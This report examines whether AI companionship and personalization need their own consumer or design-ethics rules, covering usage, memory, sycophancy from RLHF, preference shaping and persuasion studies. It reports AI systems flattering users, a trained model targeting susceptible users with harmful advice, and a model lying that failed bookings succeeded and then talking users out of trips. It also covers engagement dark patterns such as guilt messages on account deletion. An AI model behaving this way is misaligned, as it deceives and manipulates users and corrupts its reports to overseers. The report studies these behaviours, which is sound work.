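# Whether AI Personalization and Companionship Are a Distinct Consumer-Protection or Design-Ethics Problem

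## What are AI personalization and AI companionship?

AI personalization means adapting an AI system's output to an individual, using what the system has stored or inferred about that person. AI companionship means using a conversational AI product for an ongoing emotional or social relationship, whether as a friend, confidant or romantic partner. Many chatbots now offer both. Lawmakers, consumer groups and designers disagree about whether the combination needs its own rules and duties or is already covered by consumer law, existing work on deceptive design and ordinary professional ethics.

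Two hypothetical cases show the difference between personalization and companionship. In the first, a woman tells a chatbot in March that she has stopped eating meat and has two small children. When she asks for dinner ideas in April, the chatbot personalizes its answer by listing bean dishes that take half an hour. This works even if she feels nothing for the chatbot. A grocery website does something similar when it rearranges its offers around her past purchases.

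A man who opens an app every night to talk with a fictional ship's captain is using AI for companionship. The captain has a name, a face and a warm voice, and she tells him that she enjoys his company. Features like these, which make software seem like a person, are called anthropomorphic cues. Everyone who picks her from the menu might get similar messages. He comes back because he has grown fond of her, and he might do so even if the app held no information about him.

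People confided in software long before it could adapt to them. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published ELIZA, a program that could imitate a psychotherapist by turning a user's statements into questions. It matched keywords and worked the same way for everybody. Weizenbaum later recalled that his secretary, who had watched him build ELIZA, asked him to leave the room after a few exchanges with it.

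Persistent memory joins personalization to companionship in a single product. A chatbot with persistent memory stores information from earlier conversations and uses it in later ones, so the ship's captain can ask the man how Tuesday's job interview went. The stored fact makes the reply more relevant, as it did with the bean dishes, and it also makes the captain seem to have been thinking about him. The law clinic at Sciences Po, a French university, and BEUC, the umbrella group for European consumer organizations, studied companion chatbots together. They give birthdays, routines and inside jokes as examples of what such a memory can bring back, and they regard this recall as a way of simulating intimacy. Companionship probably aids personalization too, since people tell a friend things they would never type into a search box, and the chatbot can use those disclosures to personalize further.

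### Companions and general-purpose assistants

An AI companion is a conversational AI product that a company offers, or that people use, for an ongoing emotional or social relationship. Replika and Character.AI are the best-known examples. A general-purpose assistant, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, is a chatbot that a company offers for many tasks, though some people also use it for companionship.

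Sciences Po and BEUC distinguish companion products from general assistants by their marketing. Companion products promise companionship and emotional support as a primary use, whereas general assistants do not encourage users to build a relationship at the outset. The two organizations list four typical features of a companion: memory, anthropomorphic cues, affective mirroring (replies that reflect the user's mood), and constant availability, which can include unprompted messages sent through phone notifications.

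These features are not unique to companions. ChatGPT also has a memory and a voice, and is available at any hour. Whether a product counts as a companion therefore depends mostly on how the company describes it, and companies describe their products differently to different audiences. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) recounts that the maker of Character.AI called its service an AI "entertainment platform" in its bankruptcy filings. The analytics firm Appfigures looks at the product instead. According to BusinessGhana's *AI companion apps on track* (2025), the firm counts as a companion any app in which users interact with synthetic characters that have a personality, whether the company or another user made them.

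### How many people use them

General-purpose assistants have far more users than companion services such as Character.AI. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, surveyed 5,119 US adults for the Pew Research Center in February 2026. About half used chatbots, and roughly a quarter did so every day. ChatGPT reached 44% of adults, up from 34% a year earlier, and Gemini reached about a quarter. One in ten or fewer used Character.AI.

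Most of this use is unrelated to companionship. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) found that 42% of US adults had used chatbots to search for information, 10% for emotional support or advice, and 4% for companionship. That 4% is still around ten million people. Pew's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) puts the share of adults under 30 who get emotional support from chatbots at twice the adult average.

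A second survey gives a much higher number. Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* (2026) counts 27% of US adult internet users as having significant emotional or social interactions with models such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot. A third of that group, or about 9% of adult internet users, consider the chatbot a friend.

Much of the gap comes from the definitions. Pew asked people whether they used chatbots for companionship. Elon's researchers looked for signs of a bond, such as confiding in a chatbot, asking its advice on important life issues, or being unhappy at the thought of losing it. A person could easily show all of these signs and still answer no to Pew's question. The samples may differ as well. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026), another survey from the Elon center, found in May 2026 that 65% of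 US adults had used a large language model in the past week. Three months earlier, Pew had found that about half used chatbots at all, and growth over three months seems unlikely to explain the whole difference. The 4% is the safer estimate of how many people would say they use chatbots for companionship. The 27% is better read as an estimate of how many have some emotional tie to a chatbot, including many who opened it for help with practical tasks.

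Both surveys cover adults only. For teenagers, Sciences Po and BEUC cite a 2025 poll by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US advocacy group, in which nearly one in five said that they or someone they knew had been in a romantic relationship with an AI. The share who had been in one themselves may be much lower, because a single such teenager in a class could lead thirty students to answer yes.

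Counts for companion apps are patchy and measure different things. Sciences Po and BEUC collected worldwide figures of about 40 million total users for Replika and about 20 million monthly users for Character.AI. They also list more than 900 million for My AI, Snapchat's chatbot, but that number seems to describe Snapchat as a whole. BusinessGhana reports that Appfigures counted 220 million downloads of companion apps by July 2025, which will include many people who tried an app once. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that Character.AI has roughly 21 million accounts in the United States, including more than 2 million belonging to minors, but this figure also doesn't measure active users.

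These numbers are rough, but if Elon's researchers are even partly right, a great deal of companionship takes place on products that are not sold as companions, and a law limited to products sold as companions would not cover it.

### How they earn money

Chatbot companies earn money from consumers mainly through subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising. Subscription income continues until the customer cancels, in-app purchases depend on the customer's willingness to spend at a given moment, and advertising income grows with the time people spend in the app. All three can give a company reason to practice engagement optimization, which means training or tuning a product to increase time spent, messages sent or return visits.

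Character.AI's subscription revenue peaked at $2.8 million a month and was at times less than $1 million, according to Bot Mutiny, which cites the news site 404 Media's account of a court declaration by the company's chief executive. The company added advertising in mid-2025 and in-app purchases in early 2026. Its total revenue peaked at $5.3 million a month, while its computing costs averaged $10 million a month in 2025. The company filed for bankruptcy in October 2026.

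The companion app market has grown quickly from a small base. BusinessGhana reports an Appfigures estimate that consumers had spent $221 million on companion apps by July 2025, with the top 10% of apps taking 89% of the revenue. PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026) reports $150 million in mobile revenue for the first quarter of 2026, more than twelve times the figure for the same quarter of 2023. The two totals may cover different apps, so a growth rate calculated from them may be unreliable.

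General-purpose assistants draw on bigger pools of money. Sensor Tower's *Boosted by Gen-AI Services, Consumers Spent More Money in Apps than Games* (2026) credits generative AI with helping to push spending in non-game apps above spending in games for the first time, in a year when all in-app purchases totaled $167 billion. The assistants' makers can also afford to lose money for longer. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, 404 Media reporter Jason Koebler argued that OpenAI and Anthropic have repeatedly raised new cash, while Meta and Google can subsidize AI products with advertising revenue.

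When a company fails, its stored conversations can also become part of what it sells. The Character.AI Team's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) names a buyer for the platform and says that user information, including chat histories, will move with it so that people can keep using their accounts. The company denies that this amounts to selling user data to a data buyer, and it excludes the accounts of under-18s from the transfer. The News International reports that a coalition of 42 state attorneys general has objected, arguing that the buyer should remain bound by Character.AI's original privacy commitments. The court has scheduled a hearing for December 7 and 8, 2026. In the case of the man with the ship's captain, such a sale would give a company he had never heard of both the character and what he had told it in confidence.

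### Consumer protection and design ethics

Consumer protection law governs dealings between traders and buyers. Because sellers usually know far more about a product than buyers do, it bars them from exploiting that advantage through lies, hidden terms or undue pressure. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state attorneys general enforce it. In the European Union, the main legislation is the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, which national authorities apply. A typical case began in 2023, when the FTC sued Amazon, alleging that the company had tricked people into Prime subscriptions that renewed automatically and had made those who wanted to cancel go through page after page of offers. Amazon settled in 2025 for $2.5 billion without admitting wrongdoing. That case involved a buyer, a payment and a decision that the seller had allegedly distorted, all of which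 are harder to identify when someone talks to a free chatbot for three hours a night.

Design ethics concerns the duties that designers, engineers and product managers have to users and to anyone else their work affects. These duties apply whether or not a statute requires them and whether or not money changes hands. Some appear in professional codes, such as that of the Association for Computing Machinery, and some in company policies, while others exist only as arguments between colleagues. Suppose a team is deciding whether the ship's captain should send a hurt message whenever the man logs off. The team's lawyers may say that no rule forbids it, but the designers would still have to decide whether they ought to build it. Design ethics is hard to enforce because most software designers don't have a professional license that can be taken away, as a medical board can take away a doctor's.

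Both fields use the idea of a dark pattern, or deceptive design, which is a design choice that deceives or manipulates users into acting against their own interests. The designer Harry Brignull coined the term "dark pattern" in 2010, with shopping sites and sign-up forms in mind.

### What "distinct" could mean

People who call personalization and companionship a distinct problem may be making any of three claims, which are easy to confuse.

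They may mean that a company that deals with people through an artificial friend can commit a new kind of wrong against them, one that no salesman, advertiser or con artist could commit. This is a claim in moral philosophy, so a statute cannot make it true or false.

They may mean instead that separate rules are needed. Drunk driving is a form of an old wrong, recklessness with other people's lives, but legislators wrote specific offenses for it, partly because police can enforce a blood-alcohol limit more easily than a general ban on recklessness. A companion law, meaning a statute or regulation written specifically for chatbots that simulate relationships, might be worth having for the same reason, even if the underlying wrong were plain deception. Conversely, someone might believe the wrong is new and still think a technology-neutral rule, which defines a forbidden practice without naming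 the technology, is broad enough to cover it.

Or they may mean that people who build AI companions need separate professional duties. Psychotherapists, for example, may not begin romances with their patients. Abuse of trust is not a new problem, and most people are under no such flat prohibition, but the profession adopted a stricter standard because therapists' work regularly produces attachment in patients. Someone could want a similar standard for companion developers while opposing any new statute.

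A person can accept any one of these claims and reject the other two, and different evidence is relevant to each. For example, if regulators keep winning cases against chatbot companies under old statutes, the argument for new rules weakens, but those wins would do little to settle whether the wrong is new or what designers owe their users.

There are four main positions on these questions. Some people think existing law is enough and regulators should simply apply it to chatbots. Others want to extend the rules on dark patterns to cover conversations as well as buttons and menus. A third group wants a separate set of rules for simulated relationships. A fourth considers this mainly a matter of design ethics and holds the people who build the products chiefly responsible.

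Proposals often mix these. Sciences Po and BEUC, for instance, want the EU's AI Act to impose stricter requirements on the more immersive companions, and a future Digital Fairness Act to build on existing EU consumer law by banning addictive features in digital products.

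## How does a chatbot come to shape what its user wants and feels?

A chatbot's reply depends on a trained model and on the context, which is the text the software gives the model each time the user writes. The context contains the conversation so far, including the new message, and usually also instructions and notes the user didn't write. A company can therefore change how its chatbot treats people by training the model differently or by changing the context.

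### What memory stores and how it changes a reply

The model that plays the ship's captain does not change when the man closes the app. If she asks about his job interview a week later, it is because a separate program saved a note about it and copied the note into the model's context. The model writes a reply that fits the note, as it would with any other text in the context.

OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes how this note-taking developed in ChatGPT. In April 2024 the company introduced saved memories, which ChatGPT wrote down during a conversation, usually after a strong cue such as a request to remember a trip. A year later OpenAI added a background process, which it calls dreaming, that goes through past chats and writes notes without being asked. An improved version followed in June 2026, and *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier* (Bonifacic, 2026)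 reported that people who don't pay would notice the biggest difference. The new version also revises old notes, so that "going to Singapore in July" becomes "went to Singapore in July" after the trip.

The software also chooses which notes to use. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, stored files and connected apps such as Gmail among the possible sources. ChatGPT looks for relevant details when they seem likely to improve a reply. Users can read and correct a summary of what it remembers, but the summary leaves some details out. The list of sources under a reply may also be incomplete.

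OpenAI illustrates the effect with a traveler planning a few free days in Singapore. Without memory, ChatGPT suggests the famous sights and dinner at hawker centers (large open-air food courts). With memory, it plans around her interest in wildlife photography and her need for strong air conditioning, and it ranks the hawker centers low because she dislikes cramped seating. The second plan is more useful to her, but it also makes her a little less likely to find out that she enjoys hawker centers, because the software bases its suggestions on what she has said before.

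Most people don't choose what goes into these notes. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 saved memories from the chat histories of 80 ChatGPT users who donated their data. Only 4% were saved because the user explicitly asked. About 28% contained personal data as EU law defines it, and 52% contained psychological information, such as one person's fear of failure when making career decisions. ChatGPT had stored health information about 35% of the participants, although OpenAI's policy was not to save sensitive details unless the user asked.

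The exact percentages are uncertain. Dash and colleagues counted a message as a request only if it contained a word like "remember" or "store", and they labeled the entries with an AI model whose labels for personal data matched those of human annotators 74% of the time. The entries also come from the older saved-memories system. Still, a large share of them describe how people think and feel. An entry saying that someone fears failure could help a chatbot comfort him or equally help it exploit that fear, depending largely on how the chatbot was trained.

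### Why approval rewards agreement

Companies train chatbots partly on human judgments. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare two replies to the same message and pick the better one. The company uses their choices to train a second model, called a reward model, to score replies, and then trains the chatbot to write replies that score well. The reward model predicts what raters would choose, so if raters tend to prefer replies that agree with the user, those replies score higher even when the user is wrong. The result is sycophancy, a tendency to flatter or agree with the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests.

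A slight lean among raters can become a strong habit in the chatbot. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out the mathematics. In the most common kind of reward model, the chance that raters prefer reply A to reply B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

In the idealized version of the next step, training multiplies each reply's probability by e^(β × score), then rescales the results so they add up to one. The number β measures how hard the company optimizes.

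As an example with invented numbers, suppose a user holds a false belief, and before this training the model agrees with it in half of its replies. Raters prefer the agreeing reply to the one that corrects the user 55% of the time, which gives the agreeing reply a score about 0.2 higher. With this same rater bias, the trained model agrees 55% of the time if β is 1, 73% if β is 5, and 88% if β is 10.

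The mathematics also shows that training has little to amplify if the model almost never agrees with the false belief to begin with, and that harder training reduces sycophancy if raters reliably reward corrections.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model that ChatGPT used at the time. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. OpenAI finished the release on a Friday, rewrote the model's standing instructions on Sunday night to reduce the behavior, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

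The update had introduced an extra reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI concluded that this signal and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first statement, reproduced in a forum post titled *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A small number of users had tried the update before release and seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and released the update based on the favorable numbers.

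This is the company's own early account, and it doesn't separate the effect of the thumbs ratings from the effects of the other changes. But an experiment helps explain why the user tests gave no warning. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had people talk to a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. Participants rated the sycophantic model's replies higher, trusted it more and said they were more likely to use it again. A company that measured either satisfaction or return visits would have picked the sycophantic model.

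Researchers disagree about how much raters contribute to this. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) cites an earlier analysis in which replies that matched a user's views were more likely to be preferred. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) found a weaker pattern in three collections of human comparisons. Raters chose the more agreeable reply more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in one collection, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third. Much of that preference was for replies that agreed with users who were right.

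The exceptions matter for companionship because they involve subjects people bring to a companion. When users made invalid claims about morals or their dealings with other people, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, a website where the public votes on replies. In Community Alignment, which recruited annotators in five countries to study diverse values, the gap was slightly negative. So raters don't always reward flattery, but ordinary users voting on these subjects seem fairly prone to reward it.

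AI judges can introduce the same bias. Companies increasingly use one model to grade another's replies against written criteria. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a model write criteria for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The criteria for social harmony rewarded replies that avoid contentious corrections "even when the user is factually wrong." A small model agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases after training on criteria that emphasized such values, compared with 36.9% after training on criteria that emphasized their opposites. The researchers chose the 20 values because they seemed likely to produce the effect, so the three-point gap doesn't suggest that AI judges are a major cause.

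### What happens when memory meets sycophancy

Giving a model information about its user often makes it more agreeable. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), Jain, Park and colleagues had 38 people use a chatbot for two weeks, then asked five models for personal advice with and without material from those conversations. Adding a memory profile of the user increased overly agreeable advice by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini. GPT 5.1 showed no significant change.

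Bhattacharjee and colleagues ran a larger test with invented users. They placed a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before a message that invited the model to agree with something it shouldn't. Inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models. A profile of someone else made little difference, which suggests the match between profile and user matters more than the extra text. The effect shrank when a long conversation separated the profile from the message.

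All 14 models became more agreeable, but the increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A company can apparently build a chatbot that remembers its users without making it much more sycophantic. The tests used artificial profiles and single replies, so they can't show how often this effect leads to bad advice for real users.

### Learning which users are susceptible

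Paid raters usually judge replies without telling the model anything about themselves, so training on their choices teaches it what pleases raters on average. Users who press thumbs-up have often just told the chatbot about their lives, so training on their feedback can teach a model to treat people differently based on what they reveal.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, five months before the GPT-4o update. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and supplied the feedback. The researchers collected the conversations that received especially good or bad ratings, trained the model on them, and repeated the process with the new version.

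Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds of training in all four settings. In one, people in a therapy-like conversation wanted encouragement for drug use, violence or theft and rewarded the chatbot for giving it. In another, the chatbot tried to book a trip, but the booking tool failed where the user couldn't see it. The chatbot claimed that failed bookings had gone through, because users gave it poor ratings when it admitted an error. The other two settings involved people wondering whether to try something harmful and people with strong political opinions.

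The researchers then made the therapy setting more realistic by having only some users reward bad advice. Short background descriptions implied that these users were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot, and that the others were independent. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to recognize them and encouraged their harmful plans, while giving nearly everyone else appropriate advice. The result held when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility. This is personalization in the same sense as the bean dishes for a vegetarian, because the model earned the most approval by giving each kind of user what they rewarded.

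Attempts to prevent the behavior had mixed results. Williams and colleagues added ordinary safety examples to the training data, up to three quarters of the total, but this helped little. Having another model remove harmful conversations before training worked better in some settings. In the booking task it stopped the lies, but the assistant learned to talk users out of their trips, for example by raising doubts about the weather in New York. When the researchers let a trained therapy model write out its reasoning, the reasoning nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

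The experiment used no real users, and the researchers chose feedback that a model could exploit. They repeated it with Google's Gemma 2 models, but even the largest of these is small by current standards. The results show that if some users reward harmful replies, this kind of training can teach a model to target them, but not how common such users are or that any commercial chatbot has learned to pick them out.

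Later evidence supports parts of the account. The GPT-4o episode suggests that feedback from real users can push a widely used product toward sycophancy, although OpenAI did not report any selective targeting. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that models respond to a user's manner even without a profile of the user. The models agreed inappropriately with 34% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement, compared with 14% from users who seemed open to it. The study didn't trace that difference to user feedback, and models could have learned to respond this way from how people write to one another.

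### Personas, notifications and retention tests

Companies and users also shape a chatbot's behavior by writing instructions. A persona instruction is text in the context that tells the model which character to play, such as a ship's captain who is warm, a little lonely and always glad to see the user. The model needs no further training to stay in character. Such text can have a large effect. When OpenAI repaired GPT-4o, the new instructions it added on Sunday night reduced much of the problem before the company had restored the old model.

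Anthropomorphic cues then affect how the user takes the words. "I missed you" means little coming from a weather app, but the man may well be touched when the captain says it in a human voice and remembers what he was worried about. Notifications let her write first, so a conversation can start before he feels like talking.

Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, cite earlier research that links compulsive use to agreeable and empathetic replies, notifications, anthropomorphism and personalization. They analyzed 334 Reddit entries about addictive chatbot use, and they quote a message that Character.AI showed to people deleting their accounts, which warned that they would lose "the love that we shared." People who post about addiction are unusual users, so the study can't establish how common the problem is or which feature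 causes it. Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *The Siren Song of LLMs*, classify replies that steer people toward longer or repeated use as one kind of dark pattern in chatbots.

Retention tests can build up such features gradually. In an A/B test, a company gives two versions of a product to randomly chosen groups of users and compares the results. One version of the captain might say goodnight when the man does, while the other asks him one more question first. If 33% of users return the next day after the question and 31% after the plain goodnight, a company testing for retention will keep the question. After fifty such tests, the captain may be very hard to leave, even though no one at the company intended that.

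### When the system can change the preferences that judge it

In most of these examples, the chatbot learns to supply something the user wants. Preference shaping means changing what a person wants. Better measurement can't solve the problem this raises, because the system can affect the standard people use to judge it.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this problem mathematically. Researchers usually describe an AI system's task as a Markov decision process, in which the system acts, the world changes, and a fixed reward function scores the result. The paper adds a variable, θ, for the person's state of mind, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each action can change θ as well as the world, and each value of θ has its own reward function. The same evening with a chatbot can therefore score high under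 her original reward function but low under the one she has after θ changes.

Suppose a woman has three free hours one evening. She values an hour with friends at 5 and an hour of chat with a chatbot at 2. Without the chatbot's influence, she spends all three hours with friends, which is worth 15 to her. But if the chatbot can shift her values before the evening starts, so that an hour with friends is worth 1 and an hour of chat is worth 6, she spends all three hours chatting.

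| How she spends the evening | By her old preferences | By her new preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Three hours with friends | 15 | 3 |
| Three hours of chat | 6 | 18 |

Leaving her alone is best by her old preferences, but the evening of chat is best by her new ones. Carroll and colleagues call such a case normatively ambiguous, meaning that no policy is best according to every set of preferences the person could come to have.

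A designer must therefore decide which preferences count. One option is to score each hour by what she wants at the time. Leaving her alone then scores 15 and shifting her preferences scores 18, so the system shifts them. Scoring the whole evening by her preferences at the end gives the same answer. Both methods treat points from two different sets of preferences as comparable, and there may be no good reason to think an 18 under her new preferences outweighs a 15 under her old ones. Feedback data has the same flaw, because a thumbs-up counts the same whether or not her preferences have changed by the time she gives it.

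Using only her original preferences would protect her here, since the shift earns 6 and leaving her alone earns 15. But if she had started out preferring chat, the same rule would favor keeping her on chat, even if she later came to want friends. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. The Singapore plan is a mild, everyday case of something similar.

The system's incentive to change her also depends on how long it collects its score. Suppose the shift takes an hour of chat, which she still values at 2, and each later hour is worth 6. Over three hours the system earns 14 by changing her and 15 by leaving her alone. Over four hours the two are equal, and over five it earns 26 by changing her and 25 by leaving her alone. A chatbot trained to maximize use over months therefore has more incentive to change people than one trained on single replies. Shortening the period isn't a complete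 solution, because some kinds of influence raise the score immediately. Clickbait, for instance, gets a click today but loses trust later, and only a system trained over a longer period would take that loss into account.

Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible objectives and found that each one either permits influence that people may not want or is too cautious to be useful. The most cautious objective permits a policy only if the person would rate it at least as highly as doing nothing under every set of preferences they might have. This rules out the evening of chat in the invented example, but it would also rule out a good deal of education and therapy. With different labels, the same table could describe a withdrawn woman whom a chatbot coaxes into seeing friends. Most people would judge the two cases differently even though the numbers are identical, so whether the influence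 is manipulative must depend on something that isn't in the table.

The formal argument applies only where a system can change what people want. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns that personalized models might gradually move users' wishes in commercially valuable directions while seeming to serve them, and calls this "preference laundering." Neither the rater studies nor the GPT-4o episode tested this prediction. They show chatbots adapting to what users already like.

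### How harm can arise without anyone intending it

A chatbot can cause the woman to lose touch with her friends without anyone intending it. A company might train its chatbot to increase the hours people spend talking to it. The model produces many different replies, and training makes the ones that lead to longer conversations more likely. If replies that make an evening out sound tiring lengthen conversations, they will become more common, even if no engineer writes one and no one at the company ever reads one.

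The GPT-4o update shows that good intentions don't prevent this. OpenAI's published guidelines already discouraged sycophancy when it released the update. Similarly, the researchers in the booking experiment rewarded the model for satisfying users and never asked it to lie. But someone presumably wrote or approved the message about "the love that we shared", since it was part of the product's account-deletion screen. Retention tests fall between these cases, because staff choose what to measure and approve the winning version but may not know why it won.

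Evidence of intent, such as an instruction to make users dependent, would therefore reveal only some of the harm. Companies and outside investigators also have to test what the chatbot does. OpenAI said after the rollback that it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and would block a launch over worrying behavior even if user tests looked good. But average scores can miss the problem. The models that Williams and colleagues trained to exploit 2% of users scored no worse on standard sycophancy and toxicity tests than before the training. To catch that behavior, testers would have to write to the chatbot as the susceptible users do.

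## Does personalization make chatbots more persuasive?

To answer this question, researchers have to compare two versions of the same chatbot, one with information about the user and one without. Some of the best-known experiments made a different comparison, and others had too few participants to measure the difference well. These flaws explain much of the disagreement among their results.

### From matched messages to live debates

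Advertisers were tailoring messages to people's personalities long before ChatGPT, but someone had to write each version. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ChatGPT could write them instead. In four studies with 1,788 participants, messages that ChatGPT tailored to a reader's psychological profile, such as their personality traits, had more influence than messages that weren't tailored.

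Tailoring messages to demographic facts has done worse. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts discuss their earlier experiment, in which a language model adapted political messages to readers' demographic attributes and persuaded them no better than it did with untailored messages. They agree with their critics that other methods might still work. Knowing that a woman is 45 and has a degree may do little to predict which argument will persuade her.

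In both cases people read a finished message. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, instead had 900 people in the United States hold short live debates. Each participant argued an assigned side of a question, such as whether students should wear school uniforms, against either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

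GPT-4 with these personal details was the most persuasive. People who debated it had 81% higher odds of agreeing more with their opponent afterward than people who debated a human who didn't have the details. This means that when GPT-4 and the human were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 was more persuasive about 64% of the time. Its average advantage was about a third of a point on the five-point scale. GPT-4 without the details did not significantly outperform humans.

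Testing whether the personal details made the difference requires comparing the two GPT-4 groups. The original article reported a statistically significant difference between them, but Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues withdrew that result in *Author Correction* (2026), published in September 2026, because of a calculation error. The corrected estimate is that personal details raised the odds of agreement by 49%, with a 95% confidence interval from a 3% decrease to a 128% increase. That range includes both a large benefit and none. The correction leaves in place the finding that GPT-4 with personal details was more persuasive than ordinary people, who had a few minutes to type and often hadn't chosen their side.

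### What a much larger sample found

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had enough participants to detect a small effect. Almost 77,000 adults in the United Kingdom discussed political issues with one of 19 models and rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after. The researchers tried three kinds of personalization: they put the participant's opinion and reasons into the model's instructions, trained models on conversations paired with personal data, and used a reward model with the same kind of data to pick the most promising reply.

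On average, personalization added 0.43 points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no personalization method added more than one point. By comparison, a model told only to be as persuasive as possible shifted opinions by about 8.3 points, and telling it to concentrate on facts and evidence added another 2.3. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart in persuasiveness. The instruction to concentrate on facts also reduced the share of the newer GPT-4o's claims that were accurate from 78% to 62%.

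This result is consistent with the debate experiment, whose confidence interval includes a small benefit. On political questions, telling a chatbot about the user probably makes it a little more persuasive, but much less so than telling it to use a lot of evidence. Even if the average effect is small, a minority of people could be much easier to sway with personal details, like the 2% of simulated users in the experiment by Williams and colleagues.

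### When personal details bear on the decision

Most people consult chatbots about what to buy or do, not to change their own politics, and the answer often depends on their circumstances. Two experiments from 2026 tested personalization on decisions closer to these, with opposite results.

In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) recruited 240 Americans who had invested in stocks. Participants ranked three anonymized drug companies as long-term investments, discussed them with a chatbot, and ranked them again. The chatbot argued for a ranking the researchers had assigned in advance, and the evidence supported several reasonable rankings. For half of the participants, the chatbot connected its arguments to facts such as their age, job, income and household. Separately, it matched its tone to the personalities of half of the participants.

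Participants were more likely to change their ranking when the chatbot used their personal circumstances in its arguments (59%, compared with 35% when it didn't), and they moved further toward the chatbot's ranking. Matching participants' tone had no reliable effect. Participants who received the tailored arguments felt more influenced, but they didn't rate the chatbot as more trustworthy, likable or correct. A company that monitored only user ratings would therefore have missed the change in behavior.

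Those percentages may overstate the effect. Participants also rated how likely they were to invest in each company, and tailored arguments shifted those ratings toward the company the chatbot promoted no more than untailored arguments did. Participants also didn't have to invest any real money.

*Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) tested a chatbot on 407 people in the United Kingdom, who considered whether a fictional city should adopt an expert-recommended budget for the risks of a flood barrier. The chatbot gave everyone the same arguments against the experts. In some conversations it explained them with analogies from the participant's work, studies or hobbies, and in some it added praise and emojis. The plain version, with neither addition, lowered confidence in the experts the most. Personal analogies alone weakened this effect by about 7 points on a 100-point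 scale, as did warmth alone, but the version with both had roughly the same effect as the plain one. Neither addition had a detectable effect on people's decisions. In every group, more than half of those who had first approved the experts' budget rejected it after the chat.

The most likely explanation for the conflict is that someone's age and income affect which stock suits them, whereas their love of gardening has nothing to do with a flood barrier. Yazan and colleagues suggest that the extra analogies may have diluted the arguments. But the two experiments also used different tasks and measures, so the role of relevance is still a guess. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, a 2026 study of donation appeals, messages tailored to the wrong kind of person were less persuasive than generic ones. A chatbot that relied on an outdated note about its user might have the same problem.

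Other impressive results come from studies that didn't compare personalized conversations with generic ones. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment in which personalized conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 20%, an effect that lasted two months. As Yazan and colleagues point out, every conversation meant to change beliefs in that experiment was personalized, so it can't show how well a generic conversation would have worked.

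Persistent memory should help a chatbot collect the details that matter to a decision, but there is little direct evidence that it makes chatbots more persuasive. *MERIT* (2026) describes a system that uses long-term memory and a library of past experience to persuade people over many conversations. The system beat another memory system in 51 of 75 comparisons of how well the dialogue advanced its goal, but a dialogue can score well on that measure without changing anyone's mind.

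### Advertising in and around chatbot answers

Chatbot advertising is already a sizable business. According to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), Google extended ads to its AI-written search summaries on desktop computers in May 2025. OpenAI began piloting ads in ChatGPT in January 2026, and within six weeks they were reportedly earning revenue at a rate of about $100 million a year. When OpenAI announced the pilot, it said it would choose ads relevant to the conversation, label them, keep them separate from ChatGPT's answers and not let them influence the answers.

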